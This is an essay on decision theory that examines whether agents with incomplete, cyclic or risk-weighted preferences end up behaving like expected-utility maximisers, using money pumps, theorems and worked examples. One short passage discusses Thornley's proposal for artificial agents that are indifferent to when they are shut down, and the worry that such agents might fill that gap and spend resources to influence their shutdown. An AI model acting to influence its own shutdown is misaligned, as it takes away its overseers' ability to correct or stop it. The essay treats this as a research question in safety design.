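In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen wanted to show in general that gaps need not lead to losses. He calls an agent unexploitable if no pump can force a loss on it, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow either. An opportunistic agent avoids both the souring pump and the sweetening pump.

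Petersen builds on work by the philosopher Richard Bradley, who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. It is enough that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next. Preferences without such cycles are exactly those that one could extend to a complete and transitive ordering. Bradley also proposes that the agent choose by first eliminating every option that it likes strictly less than another, and then any option that it regards as exactly as good as an eliminated one.

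Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans and adds a memory of how they compared earlier. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. When the agent has the album in the souring pump, going back to the egg for a dollar would be acceptable if it considered only the remaining options, but it rules that plan out because it was worse than keeping the egg. The memory only narrows the choice among acceptable plans, so it never makes the agent choose something it disprefers.

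When the agent knows what each choice leads to, the rule makes even a naive agent opportunistic. Any plan it accepts at the start remains acceptable, and it never later accepts a continuation it would have rejected at the start. The same holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A sophisticated agent that follows the rule doesn't need this condition. The memory is essential for a sophisticated agent. Petersen shows that with Bradley's rule alone, such an agent can still miss a sure gain or accept a sure loss.

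For uncertain choices, Petersen represents the agent's preferences by a set of functions, each of which values a lottery by averaging over its outcomes. The proofs therefore apply to agents that depart from expected utility only by having gaps in their preferences. They don't apply to the example agent, or to one that gives up independence to keep Negative Dominance.

### Would the agent gain by filling its gaps?

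Wentworth and Lorell argue that even if nobody can exploit an agent with gaps, it has something to gain by filling them. Their example is a pair of people who share a pizza and receive a few random offers to change the topping, which either of them can veto. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

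John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either topping, so as a pair they have preference gaps there. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom.

Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that their overall chance of getting anchovy stays the same, and the contract only shifts probability from mushroom to pepperoni. If it shifts ten percentage points, each gains 0.1 on average. Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of these and a third option. They conclude that such gaps are unstable, and that an agent without them maximises some utility function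 over the options.

They acknowledge some weaknesses. The pair is short-sighted when trading but far-sighted when signing the contract, which makes most sense if a designer, or a process like evolution, shapes the agent's preferences beforehand. The two must also agree on how likely the various offers are.

Thornley answered that the gain comes from the veto rule and not from the gaps. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule and knows it can get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy won't stay with mushroom, so the contract adds nothing. An agent that can't see that far ahead never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer might have a reason to change them, but that depends on the offers. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses between the egg and the album. There is a 50% chance that choosing the album would later let it get the egg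 plus a dollar; otherwise, choosing the egg would later let it get the album plus a dollar. If the agent chooses the egg with probability p, its chance of missing a sure gain is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is, so filling the gap in either direction wouldn't help.

Wentworth objected that a far-sighted agent may still not know which offers will come. Thornley replied that it can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent will later be offered pepperoni, and it would accept with probability p. Switching to anchovy then gives it a 0.5p chance of ending up with pepperoni and a 1 − 0.5p chance of ending up with anchovy. It can compare this lottery with mushroom, and whichever it picks, it won't follow a dominated strategy.

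This protects each choice, but an agent that settles its gaps at random can still do worse than necessary. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent the album on heads and the egg on tails, and the agent can then pay a dollar to swap for the other item. Neither swap goes against its preferences, and since it hasn't turned anything down, Thornley's backward-looking policy allows both. If it swaps half the time in either case, it has the same 50% chance of each item as if it had always refused, but it pays a dollar half the time. As in Jaffray's examples, harmless steps from different plans combine into a bad plan. Before the toss, the agent would gladly commit to refusing. So Wentworth and Lorell are right that commitments can help an agent with gaps. But the agent only needs to rule out swapping in both cases, which it can do without forming a preference between the egg and the album.

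### Does a history-dependent chooser act as if its preferences were complete?

Thornley has conceded that an agent with gaps must be resolute to be safe from every pump, and that within any one pump it then behaves as if its preferences were complete. In the souring pump, it ends up with the egg or the album, never with the egg minus a dollar. An agent that was indifferent between the egg and the album, and preferred both to the egg minus a dollar, could do the same.

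This matters to Thornley because he hopes to build artificial agents that have a gap in their preferences between earlier and later shutdown, and so won't spend resources to influence when they are shut down. If protecting themselves leads such agents to fill the gap, the proposal may fail.

Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but the rule would equally have let it go to the water. Wentworth answered in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that this makes no difference to what the agent does afterwards. If it picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, it has only filled its gaps sooner.

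Offers that the agent didn't foresee make the problem harder. Suppose it chooses the album over the egg, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. To avoid a loss, it has to refuse, as if it preferred the album. Petersen proves that some choices remain arbitrary however many such offers arrive, provided the agent's options fall into classes such that it can compare any two options within a class but none from different classes. There are then always at least as many options it can pick between arbitrarily as there are classes. This condition is demanding, and it fails for the egg and the album if the agent would take the egg once it came with $1 million. An agent with ordinary gaps may keep closing them as it makes choices, which bears on whether well-protected agents end up maximising expected utility.

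The agent's choices in one series of offers still don't determine its choices in another. Suppose it inherits the album, without ever having had the egg, and can swap it for the egg minus a dollar. It has turned nothing down, so it may accept or refuse. An agent with complete and transitive preferences would be willing to do either only if it were indifferent between the album and the egg minus a dollar. But then it would strictly prefer the egg to the album, and would never give up the egg for the album in the souring pump, whereas the agent with the gap sometimes does. A complete ordering of final outcomes can therefore match the choices of the agent with the gap in either case alone, but not in both.

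## Does a well-protected agent end up maximising expected utility anyway?

An agent that keeps closing the gaps in its preferences as it makes choices, or sticks to plans that no exploiter can profit from, may come to behave much like an expected-utility maximiser. Whether it becomes one depends on how we define maximising expected utility.

### A description after the fact or a guide in advance

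Once an agent has finished a series of choices, it is usually easy to find a utility function that it could have been maximising. If it chose among sure outcomes, we can assign 1 to the outcome it ended up with and 0 to the others. But this function couldn't have guided the agent, because we can only write it down once we know what the agent chose. It is a much stronger claim that a single utility function, fixed in advance, yields the agent's choices in every situation it might face.

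People often treat these claims as the same. In an online discussion of resolute choice, one participant argued that once an agent has settled on a plan that avoids a money pump, we can represent it as satisfying the VNM axioms. Another replied that this fails for cyclic preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker resolves to stop at the two-lump cup. When the exploiter offers her one lump for a penny, she refuses. But in a one-off choice between two lumps and one lump minus a penny, she would take the one lump. No utility function yields both choices, since each option would need a higher utility than the other. The first participant answered that the claim was only about a single sequence of actions. On that reading it is correct, but we can't use it to predict what the agent will do next time.

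### Choices in unlikely branches

*Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal, 1994) goes further, with a theorem about agents that are dynamically consistent in Machina's sense, meaning that they still take into account the risks they have already run. If such an agent's preferences are differentiable, they come arbitrarily close to those of an expected-utility maximiser after an event of sufficiently low probability.

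To see why, let V be the function that gives each lottery its value to the agent. Suppose the agent reaches a choice node with probability p, and otherwise gets the lottery R. If it chooses X at the node, its overall lottery is (1−p)R + pX, which differs very little from R when p is small. A smooth function is almost linear over small changes, just as a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. So

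V((1−p)R + pX) ≈ V(R) + p(E_X[u_R] − E_R[u_R]).

Here the local utility function u_R measures how much a little extra probability of each outcome would add to V, starting from R, and E_X[u_R] is its expectation under X. E_X[u_R] is the only term that depends on the agent's choice, so the agent ranks its options by it. The approximation error shrinks faster than p, so when p is small it matters only if two options are nearly tied.

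Almost any situation an agent reaches was unlikely when it made its plan early in life. An agent that still judged its choices by that plan would therefore behave nearly like an expected-utility maximiser most of the time. But its utility function would depend on R, which includes things that could have happened but didn't.

With a finite list of outcomes and r(p) = p², the example agent values a lottery by multiplying each step up in utility by the squared probability of getting at least that much, then adding the results. This value is a smooth function of the probabilities. To get u_R, we multiply each step up in utility by the slope of r, which is twice the probability that R gives at least that much. Suppose the agent reaches an unlikely branch where it can choose between $1 million and the gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

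| What it would otherwise have had | u_R($0) | u_R($1m) | u_R($5m) | Choice in the branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m for certain | 0 | 2 | 2 | The million |
| A 10% chance of $5m | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | The gamble |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | The gamble |

In the top row, the exact calculation and the approximation give the same choice whenever the branch's probability is below about 0.218. Event E has a probability of 0.11, so they agree in this case.

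*Decision theory and the “almost implies near” phenomenon* (Chambers and Echenique, 2025) shows that preferences that nearly satisfy independence have a representation close to expected utility. This is a reasonable way to understand closeness within one branch, but it doesn't make the agent close to a maximiser overall, because the top two rows of the table require different utility functions.

In the bottom row, the approximation gives no ranking because the slope of r is zero at zero. If the agent would otherwise have had nothing, the overall lottery's value is exactly p² times the value of X. Multiplying by p² doesn't change any ranking, so the agent still has Allais preferences within this branch, however unlikely the branch was. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't guarantee convergence.

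The ranking does converge if r has a positive slope at zero. Dread of risk may distort agents' choices, so Noor (2011), in *Removed Preferences*, studies what they would prefer at a distance from risk, created by mixing every lottery with more and more of the zero outcome. For rank-dependent theories, the family that includes Buchak's, the resulting preferences are essentially those of an expected-utility maximiser with the agent's own utilities. The proof divides by the slope at zero, so it doesn't cover the example agent.

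Noor discusses a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount and has r(p) = (p + p²)/2, whose slope at zero is one half. It values the gamble at $4,000 × 0.72 = $2,880 and takes the $3,000. If we divide both chances by four, the 25% chance of $3,000 is worth about $469 and the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $480, so it switches to the $4,000 gamble. It makes the same choice as an expected utility maximiser with the same values for money whenever we scale both chances to less than about 45% of the original. With r(p) = p², it would choose the $3,000 prize at every scale.

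### One utility function for a whole plan

If all of an agent's choices lie in unlikely branches of the same tree, R is roughly the overall lottery that the agent's plan yields, so it is nearly the same for each choice. A single local utility function then describes everything the agent does in that tree.

For the example agent, this description is exact however likely the branches are. Because r is convex, V never falls below its straight-line approximation at any lottery. Any plan with a higher expected local utility than the agent's favourite would therefore also have a higher value, so no such plan can be available. When the example agent picks its best plan from a finite set, it therefore always maximises the expectation of some utility function.

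The agent can't use this function to find the plan, because the function depends on which plan it picks. Suppose a draw leads to one of 100 equally likely branches, each offering a choice between the million and the gamble. If the agent plans to take the million in every branch, its overall lottery is $1 million for certain, worth 1, and the local utilities are 0, 2 and 2, which make the million the better choice in every branch. If it plans to gamble in every branch, its overall lottery is worth 1.653, and the local utilities are in the ratio 0 : 1 : 2, which makes the gamble the better choice in every branch.

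An agent that started with the cautious plan and reconsidered one branch at a time would never change anything, even though the other plan is much better by the agent's own standards. To find the better plan, it has to compare whole plans using its risk-weighted preferences. It doesn't use expected utility in this search, although its final choice can be described as maximising expected utility.

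### Preferences that avoid the convergence

In *Dynamic consistency and reference points* (1997), Segal showed that the preferences at each node of a tree can be dynamically consistent and satisfy reduction of compound lotteries without converging to expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser's indifference curves, the sets of lotteries it likes equally, are all straight. Segal argued that the preferences at a later node must have one straight indifference curve, but that the others can have any shape.

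We can treat the lottery that the agent planned to choose as a reference point. To carry out the plan, the agent needs to know only which lotteries are better than, as good as or worse than the planned one. Dynamic consistency fixes these groups, and by the approximation above, the boundary between the better and worse lotteries is nearly straight at an unlikely node. Dynamic consistency doesn't fix how the agent ranks two lotteries that are both worse than the planned one.

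On this reading, the extra freedom makes a difference only if the planned option turns out to be unavailable and the agent has to choose among worse ones. The agent could then have Allais preferences over the remaining options, even after a very unlikely event.

### How many draws can depart from expected utility?

The results so far assume that the agent cares only about overall probabilities. An agent can also keep dynamic consistency and separability by dropping that assumption and caring about the order of the draws. *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1998) examines how far such an agent can depart from expected utility.

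Their agent works backwards through the decision tree, replacing each lottery with the sure amount it likes equally well. They add a condition called sequential consistency, which requires that if the agent uses one family of theories at every step, its ranking of whole plans must belong to the same family. An agent that finds a family's axioms convincing would presumably not want to break them when it compares plans.

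The effect of this condition differs widely between families:

| Family of theories | Where the agent can depart from expected utility |
|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility | Only in the last stage |
| Betweenness: if the agent likes two lotteries equally, it likes any mixture of them equally too | Only in the first stage |
| Weighted utility: each outcome's probability also gets a weight that depends on the outcome | Nowhere |
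| Multiple priors: the agent considers several probability distributions and uses the lowest expected utility that any of them gives | In every stage |

The proof for rank-dependent theories uses the fact that an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Suppose one branch leads to a good outcome or a middling one, and another branch contains an outcome worse than both. By separability, how the agent trades off the good outcome against the middling one can't depend on the other branch. If the outcome in the other branch improves until it lies between the two, the good outcome keeps its rank and weight, so the middling outcome must keep its weight too, although its rank has changed. Repeating this argument for the other cases shows that the weights in the first draw must behave like ordinary probabilities.

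If the example agent accepted these conditions, it would use ordinary probabilities for E and apply r only to the gamble that follows. When it gets $1 million if E doesn't occur, it would value the plan of gambling at 0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 1.653, or about 1.072. It would therefore plan to gamble and then do so. In a tree with 100 stages, it would behave as a maximiser in 99 of them. The remaining exception could also shrink, because if the gamble took place in two draws, the agent could apply r only to the second.

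Of these conditions, an agent is most likely to reject sequential consistency. Sarin and Wakker point out that the condition adds no restriction if the family includes every continuous preference ordering that favours better outcomes. The agent is pushed towards expected utility only if it requires its ranking of whole plans to follow the same narrow theory as its single choices.

An agent can avoid the restriction and still use multiple priors if its set of priors includes every combination of the probabilities it allows at different nodes. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) derive a similar condition for another theory of ambiguity aversion in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*.

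Some requirements on behaviour in trees lead only to betweenness, which is weaker than independence. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, defend three such requirements and show that each is equivalent to betweenness if the agent's behaviour in trees maximises a continuous, monotone preference over lotteries. An agent could meet them without maximising expected utility, but the example agent would have to change, because it violates betweenness. It is indifferent between $1 million and a 70.7% chance of $5 million, yet it values a coin toss between them less than either, at 0.854.

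### Agents that settle their preferences as they go

In 2014 Armstrong proposed an "unlosing agent", which starts with gaps, cycles and other flaws in its preferences but follows a general rule against pointless losses. It keeps track of its past choices and repairs its preferences only when they might lead to such a loss. Suppose it prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. Starting in San Francisco, it might take a taxi to Oakland and another to San Jose, then stay there because it notices that the next trip would take it back to San Francisco. It might also notice the cycle at the start and stay in San Francisco.

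Armstrong argued that the more varied the choices such an agent faces, the more it will resemble an expected-utility maximiser. On this view, a maximiser is just an unlosing agent that has already faced every possible choice between lotteries. The utility function that emerges depends on accidents such as where the agent started, but Armstrong replied that a utility function fixed in advance also depends on its designer's arbitrary decisions.

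A reader objected that the agent violates independence in the meantime. Suppose its circumstances determine which of two utility functions it ends up using, one ranking X above Y and the other ranking Y above X. It might use the first to choose X over Y, and in other circumstances use the second to choose a coin toss for Y or Z over a coin toss for X or Z. Independence requires the two choices to match.

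In reply, Armstrong distinguished between satisfying the axioms over every possible decision and satisfying them over the decisions the agent actually faces. He saw no reason why an agent that nobody could exploit should have to satisfy them over every possible decision. For example, an agent that knew two outcomes were impossible would have no reason to form a preference between them. This is a good answer as far as money pumps are concerned, because the agent repairs its preferences when it meets one.

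But waiting to repair a cycle can be expensive. Another reader imagined an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a dollar. Someone gives it one of the three at random, then twice lets it pay a dollar to swap what it has for the one it prefers. If it repairs the cycle only when the next trade would return it to the option it started with, it pays both times. It ends up two dollars poorer, with the same equal chance of having each option as before.

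Armstrong agreed that some ways of breaking cycles are better than others and suggested that a forward-looking agent could break them at the beginning. His critic answered that such an agent would then satisfy the VNM axioms. That is true of its choices among these three outcomes, which it would have to rank before the draw. It could still leave its other preferences unsettled until other offers depended on them.

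### Does choosing a whole policy require expected utility?

Benja Fallenstein took the opposite view in *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012). Fallenstein had wondered about violating independence only where nobody could take advantage of it, but came to think this would be a mistake for reasons other than exploitation. An agent that wants to save as many lives as possible is trying to steer the future in a particular direction, so it seems odd that the best plan for saving lives at 12:01 should depend on what the agent could have chosen at 11:59.

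Fallenstein imagines a perfect reasoner that can work out its response to every possible situation and write all the responses in a table. Its only choice is then which table to use. Fallenstein argues that the reasoner must be able to rank the tables, and that the ranking should depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes they lead to.

This much doesn't require expected utility. The example agent can calculate the risk-weighted value of every table and follow the best one, as a resolute agent does with plans. Deriving independence requires a further step.

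Fallenstein supports that step with a story in which an imaginary being called Omega invites you to bet on a fair coin. A winning bet pays $10,000 on heads or $100 on tails, and a losing bet pays $1. There is also a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case you will probably get a book whatever you bet. If you knew that Omega was still there, you would prefer heads, and if you knew that it had left, you wouldn't care, so you should bet on heads. Fallenstein then requires the same reasoning to hold for all lotteries and all probabilities, which gives the independence axiom.

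The story is convincing, but it doesn't test independence. Betting on heads gives the same chance of winning as betting on tails, with a larger prize, so anyone who prefers more money would choose heads, including the example agent. The agent departs from Fallenstein's reasoning when one option is safer and the other offers a larger possible gain, as in the choice between the million and the gamble. The argument therefore depends mostly on extending the betting example to all lotteries.

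Fallenstein also defends independence by comparing it with a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave it just as likely, you should already consider it more likely. Similarly, if one result would make an action more attractive and the other wouldn't make it less so, you should already find it more attractive. But the rule about evidence holds because the current probability of a hypothesis is an average of the probabilities it would have after each result. The value of an action is a similar average if it is an expected utility, which someone who accepts Buchak's theory denies.

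A better reason for the extension is Fallenstein's view that an agent should care about outcomes and shouldn't try to bring about one probability distribution for its own sake. The example agent can accept this, since it cares only about money. But it still needs a rule for trading a chance of more money against a chance of less, and caring only about outcomes doesn't determine that rule.

Fallenstein's case is stronger for agents that violate only continuity. Suppose an agent wants to save lives but refuses to accept even the smallest additional chance that infinitely many people will be tortured. Fallenstein shows that, with finitely many outcomes, the agent still has a utility function for its most important concern and always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Its other concerns matter only when two options are exactly tied. Exact ties should be rare for a perfect reasoner,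 and a limited reasoner that finds an apparent tie can put more effort into checking whether the probabilities of torture are really equal. So for almost all practical purposes, the agent follows a single utility function that it could write down in advance.

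## Do many gambles give the agent a reason to conform even if nobody exploits it?

A long series of good gambles is much safer, for its size, than any one of them. An agent that dislikes risk may therefore accept the series even though it would turn down each gamble on its own. If the series is long enough, the agent may choose almost entirely by the average result, as an expected-utility maximiser does. This argument doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent, and it doesn't assume the independence axiom.

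### Armstrong's theorem

Armstrong (2009) proved a theorem of this kind in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*. He keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replaces independence with two conditions. Both conditions refer to a lottery's mean and standard deviation (how far results typically fall from the mean), measured in units of utility.

- Standard deviation bound: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the agent prefers any lottery with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation below δμ to getting (1 − ε)μ for certain.
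- Not risk-loving: the agent never prefers a lottery with a positive mean μ to getting μ for certain.

So a lottery that is narrow enough is worth almost its mean, and no lottery is worth more than its mean.

Suppose the agent will receive n independent offers, each a lottery with mean β > 0 and a standard deviation below K. According to the theorem, if n is large enough, the agent must accept at least a proportion 1 − ε of them:

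1. If it accepts everything, the total has mean nβ. The variances of independent lotteries add up, so the standard deviation of the total is below K√n.
2. This is narrow enough for the first condition if K√n ≤ δnβ, which means n ≥ (K/(βδ))².
3. The agent then prefers accepting everything to getting (1 − ε)nβ for certain.
4. If it refuses more than εn of the lotteries, the mean of the rest is below (1 − ε)nβ. Since it isn't risk-loving, it likes the rest no better than their mean for certain, and so less than accepting everything.

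With β = 1, K = 10 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 10,000 lotteries. A single lottery may have a standard deviation almost ten times its mean, but the total of all 10,000 has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation below 1,000.

If the means differ but are all at least β, the same proof shows that the means of the lotteries the agent accepts must add up to at least a fraction 1 − ε of the sum of the means of all the lotteries offered.

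The example agent, whose risk function is r(p) = p², meets both conditions. It values a lottery at the average of the worse of two independent draws, because the probability that both draws reach a given level is the square of the probability that one does. This average is at most about 0.71 standard deviations below the lottery's mean. If the agent accepted all 10,000 lotteries, it would value them at 9,290 or more, so its best plan refuses at most about 7% of them.

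### What the theorem assumes about utility

The VNM theorem derives the utility function from the axioms. Without independence, the axioms don't supply one, so a lottery has no mean or standard deviation until someone supplies a utility function. Armstrong points out that a 99.999% chance of £1 is a very wide lottery for someone who assigns a utility of one to £1 and minus ten billion to getting nothing, even though it looks narrow.

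Armstrong revised his post to stress this after two readers raised it. Another reader asked why an agent that violates independence should care about any such function. He answered that his result is about the "expected" part of expected utility, not the "utility" part. This means that an agent that already has a scale on which narrow lotteries are worth about their mean should mostly maximise the mean on that scale. The example agent has such a scale because Buchak's theory includes a utility function, but an agent that only ranks lotteries may not have one.

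The theorem doesn't prove independence either. Independence is about mixing lotteries, where the agent gets one or the other. Armstrong instead adds them, so the agent gets both. Wei Dai, who read an earlier version of the argument, asked which of the two Armstrong meant, and another reader then objected that the whole argument rested on confusing them. The example agent meets Armstrong's conditions and still has Allais preferences when it faces a single choice.

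### Samuelson's coin flip

The best-known example of this pattern is a lunchtime conversation that the economist Paul Samuelson reported in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He offered his colleagues a coin flip that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would take 100 such flips. On average the hundred flips win $5,000, and they lose money less than one time in a thousand.

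The example agent would give the same answer. Suppose from here on that its utility is the number of dollars it gains or loses. One flip is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25. Three flips can bring −$300, $0, $300 or $600, and the probabilities of getting at least $0, $300 and $600 are 7/8, 1/2 and 1/8. The agent squares these probabilities, so a bundle of three flips is worth −300 + 300 × (49/64 + 16/64 + 1/64) = 9.375.

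| Flips in the bundle | Value of the bundle | Value per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 | −25 |
| 2 | −12.5 | −6.25 |
| 3 | 9.375 | 3.125 |
| 10 | about 236 | about 24 |
| 100 | about 4,155 | about 42 |

The agent refuses one or two flips but accepts three or more. The value per flip approaches $50, which is what a flip is worth to a maximiser with the same utilities.

Suppose three flips come one at a time, and the agent sees each result before it decides about the next. If it has foresight but no resolve, it reasons backward from the last flip. By then its earlier wins and losses are settled, so it values the flip at −25 and will refuse it. That makes the second flip the last one it could accept, so it refuses that too, and then the first for the same reason. It takes none of the flips, although it would have paid up to $9.375 for all three as a bundle.

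A resolute agent can plan to accept all three. After two losses, however, it has to take a third flip that it would by then pay $25 to avoid. (Since it sees the results, it can do a little better by planning to stop after its first win, which is worth about 10.94.)

Foresight is enough if the agent learns no results until the end. If it has already accepted one or two flips, those bets are still open when the third offer comes, and each further flip improves the bundle. The agent can therefore trust itself to keep accepting, so it takes all three. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, says the timing of the results makes no difference to a sophisticated agent, but that is true only if the agent ignores bets that are still open.

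Thoma also points out that backward induction can't start if no flip is known to be the last. A sophisticated agent may then accept the present flip, provided it thinks several more are likely and expects to accept them. If it expects to refuse them, the present flip is worth −25 and it refuses, so either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

### Why a maximiser may refuse all hundred flips

Samuelson thought his colleague had made a mistake, because the colleague claimed to maximise expected utility. Suppose a maximiser would refuse the flip at every level of wealth it could reach during the series. Then it would refuse the last flip however the earlier ones had turned out, so it prefers the series without that flip. The same reasoning applies to each earlier flip in turn, so the maximiser would refuse the whole series.

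For a maximiser with u = −e^(−x/100), where x is its gain in dollars, one flip is as bad as losing about $36 for certain, whatever its wealth. A hundred flips are as bad as losing about $3,554, even though the maximiser would almost certainly come out ahead.

Samuelson's proof doesn't work for the example agent. Whether it has won or lost the first flip, it would rather not take the second. But if it has to take the first flip and decide in advance whether to take the second, it prefers two flips, which it values at −12.5, to one, which it values at −25. A maximiser can't have this combination of preferences, because its value for a plan is the average of the plan's values after each result.

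Armstrong's theorem doesn't apply to the cautious maximiser. Each flip has a negative mean on the maximiser's own utility scale. If we measure in dollars, the maximiser violates the standard deviation bound, since it would rather have nothing than a very long series of flips whose total has a small standard deviation compared with its mean. Anyone who uses the theorem to recommend maximising average wealth therefore assumes that utility is proportional to wealth, at least over the sums at stake.

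Samuelson's result requires the agent to refuse the flip at every level of wealth. This is a demanding condition, and he warned against extending the result to cases that don't meet it. If the agent would accept the flip once richer, a long series may be worth taking. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, considers the same question for people who mind a bet of a given size less as they get richer.

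The condition also has an odd consequence. Thoma cites a calculation by the economists Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler showing that if a maximiser turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 at every level of wealth, it must also turn down any even chance of losing $100, however much it could win. This is one reason to look for a theory in which dislike of small risks doesn't come from the utility of money.

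Samuelson also rejected the colleague's reason, which was that he was virtually sure to come out ahead. Someone who always picks the option more likely to leave them better off can have circular preferences. Suppose gamble X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, and gamble Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. This person prefers X to doing nothing, and doing nothing to Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z turns out better than X almost three times in four, so they also prefer Z to X.

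According to Samuelson, the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. An insurance company makes its owners safer by dividing the risks among more owners. Insuring more ships is not enough by itself.

The cautious maximiser would value the hundred small bets at about $49 and a single one at about 49 cents, since its utility function is almost linear over small amounts. The example agent values a single small bet at −25 cents, so making the bet small isn't enough for it to accept. It accepts the hundred, which it values at about $41.55, only because the bets are independent and so partly offset one another.

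### When gambles don't average out

The theorem guarantees nothing when there are few gambles, although the agent may accept them anyway. For the coin flip, β is 50 and K is about 150. The theorem guarantees that the example agent will accept 90% of the flips once there are about 450 of them, but the agent accepts every flip in a bundle of just three. The theorem's threshold is much higher because it must hold for any lotteries with the same mean and standard deviation.

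Correlation is a more serious problem, because a longer series may not help. If a single toss decides all 100 flips, the bundle is one flip to win $20,000 or lose $10,000, which the example agent values at −2,500.

Weaker correlations matter too. If every pair of lotteries has correlation ρ and each lottery has standard deviation K, the standard deviation of the total, divided by its mean, can't fall below K√ρ/β. With K = 10, β = 1 and a correlation of only 0.1, this minimum is about 3.2, so the series never becomes narrow enough for a δ of 0.1, however many lotteries it contains. Investments that all lose value in the same crash have this problem.

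The theorem also requires that each round's gain or loss be added to the agent's wealth. Suppose each round instead multiplies everything the agent owns by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Its wealth grows by 5% a round on average, but after 100 rounds the standard deviation is more than 4,000 times the mean. The example agent would refuse to commit to a series of these rounds, whatever its length.

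Ergodicity economics, which *On The Independence Axiom* favours, recommends maximising the growth rate in such cases. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, objected to the idea that this maximises, or nearly maximises, expected utility over a long series. Here too, a long run doesn't determine which utility function the agent should have.

Rare disasters can raise the threshold beyond any realistic number of choices. A gamble that gains 2 almost every time but loses 1,000,000 with a probability of one in a million has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 1,000. With δ = 0.1, the theorem starts to apply at about 100 million such gambles.

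Armstrong illustrates the difference with insurance. Someone who follows his conditions will probably insure their health but not their household appliances, even though both policies cost more than they pay out on average. Appliance breakdowns are frequent and cheap enough for their costs to average out over a lifetime, but serious illnesses are not.

### Does a lifetime of choices leave room for risk aversion?

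Few people are offered 100 coin flips at once, but Thoma points out that people make similar choices over and over, such as whether to cycle to work or take an unreliable train, and whether to have lunch at a dependable place or an unpredictable one. A resolute agent would often take the safe option if it judged each choice alone, but would mostly take the option with the better average outcome if it planned for all of them together.

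Many decision theorists think that an agent is justified in considering a problem narrowly only if it can expect to make the same decision when it considers everything relevant. By this standard, a resolute agent that follows Buchak's theory shouldn't consider its small gambles one at a time, and Thoma concludes that it will choose approximately like an expected-utility maximiser. The theory would then fail to support the everyday caution that was supposed to count in its favour.

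One could reply that the agent may decide for itself how many choices to consider together, but Thoma argues that the theory would then give little guidance, because its advice changes with the grouping. The risk function also wouldn't describe a steady attitude to risk, since an agent with the same function would be cautious or bold depending on how it grouped its choices.

Wilkinson argues in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that agreement with risk-neutral choice has important exceptions. One concerns options with the same mean. The example agent prefers 1 for certain to an even chance of 2 or nothing, however often the choice comes up. Another concerns attitudes to risk so extreme that a lifetime doesn't contain enough gambles to offset them. Sophisticated agents also become more cautious towards the end of their lives, when few risks are left.

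Wilkinson adds that an agent could be mildly cautious in everyday choices if its risk function were extreme enough. This would preserve the intuition about everyday caution, but the agent would be far more cautious when it faced a large risk with little else to offset it.

Thoma's conclusion seems right for moderate agents and modest stakes, and it doesn't always depend on resolve. Suppose the example agent is already committed to one coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. Adding a second, independent flip raises the combined value of its gambles from −25 to −12.5, so it accepts. Most people face many risks at any time, including risks to their jobs, health and savings. An agent that takes these into account will be less cautious about a small new risk, unless the new risk tends to go wrong when the others do.

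### A single choice with very high stakes

Other risks make a new one acceptable only if they are large enough relative to it. Suppose the example agent has 100 ordinary flips outstanding and someone offers it a larger flip that also wins twice what it can lose. The agent will accept if the possible loss is below about $1,700. With 10,000 ordinary flips outstanding, the limit is about $17,000, because the spread of the total grows only with the square root of the number of flips. The agent would need about 350,000 ordinary flips outstanding to accept a flip that could lose $100,000. With only 100, that flip would lower its total value by about $24,600, almost as much as if it had no other risks.

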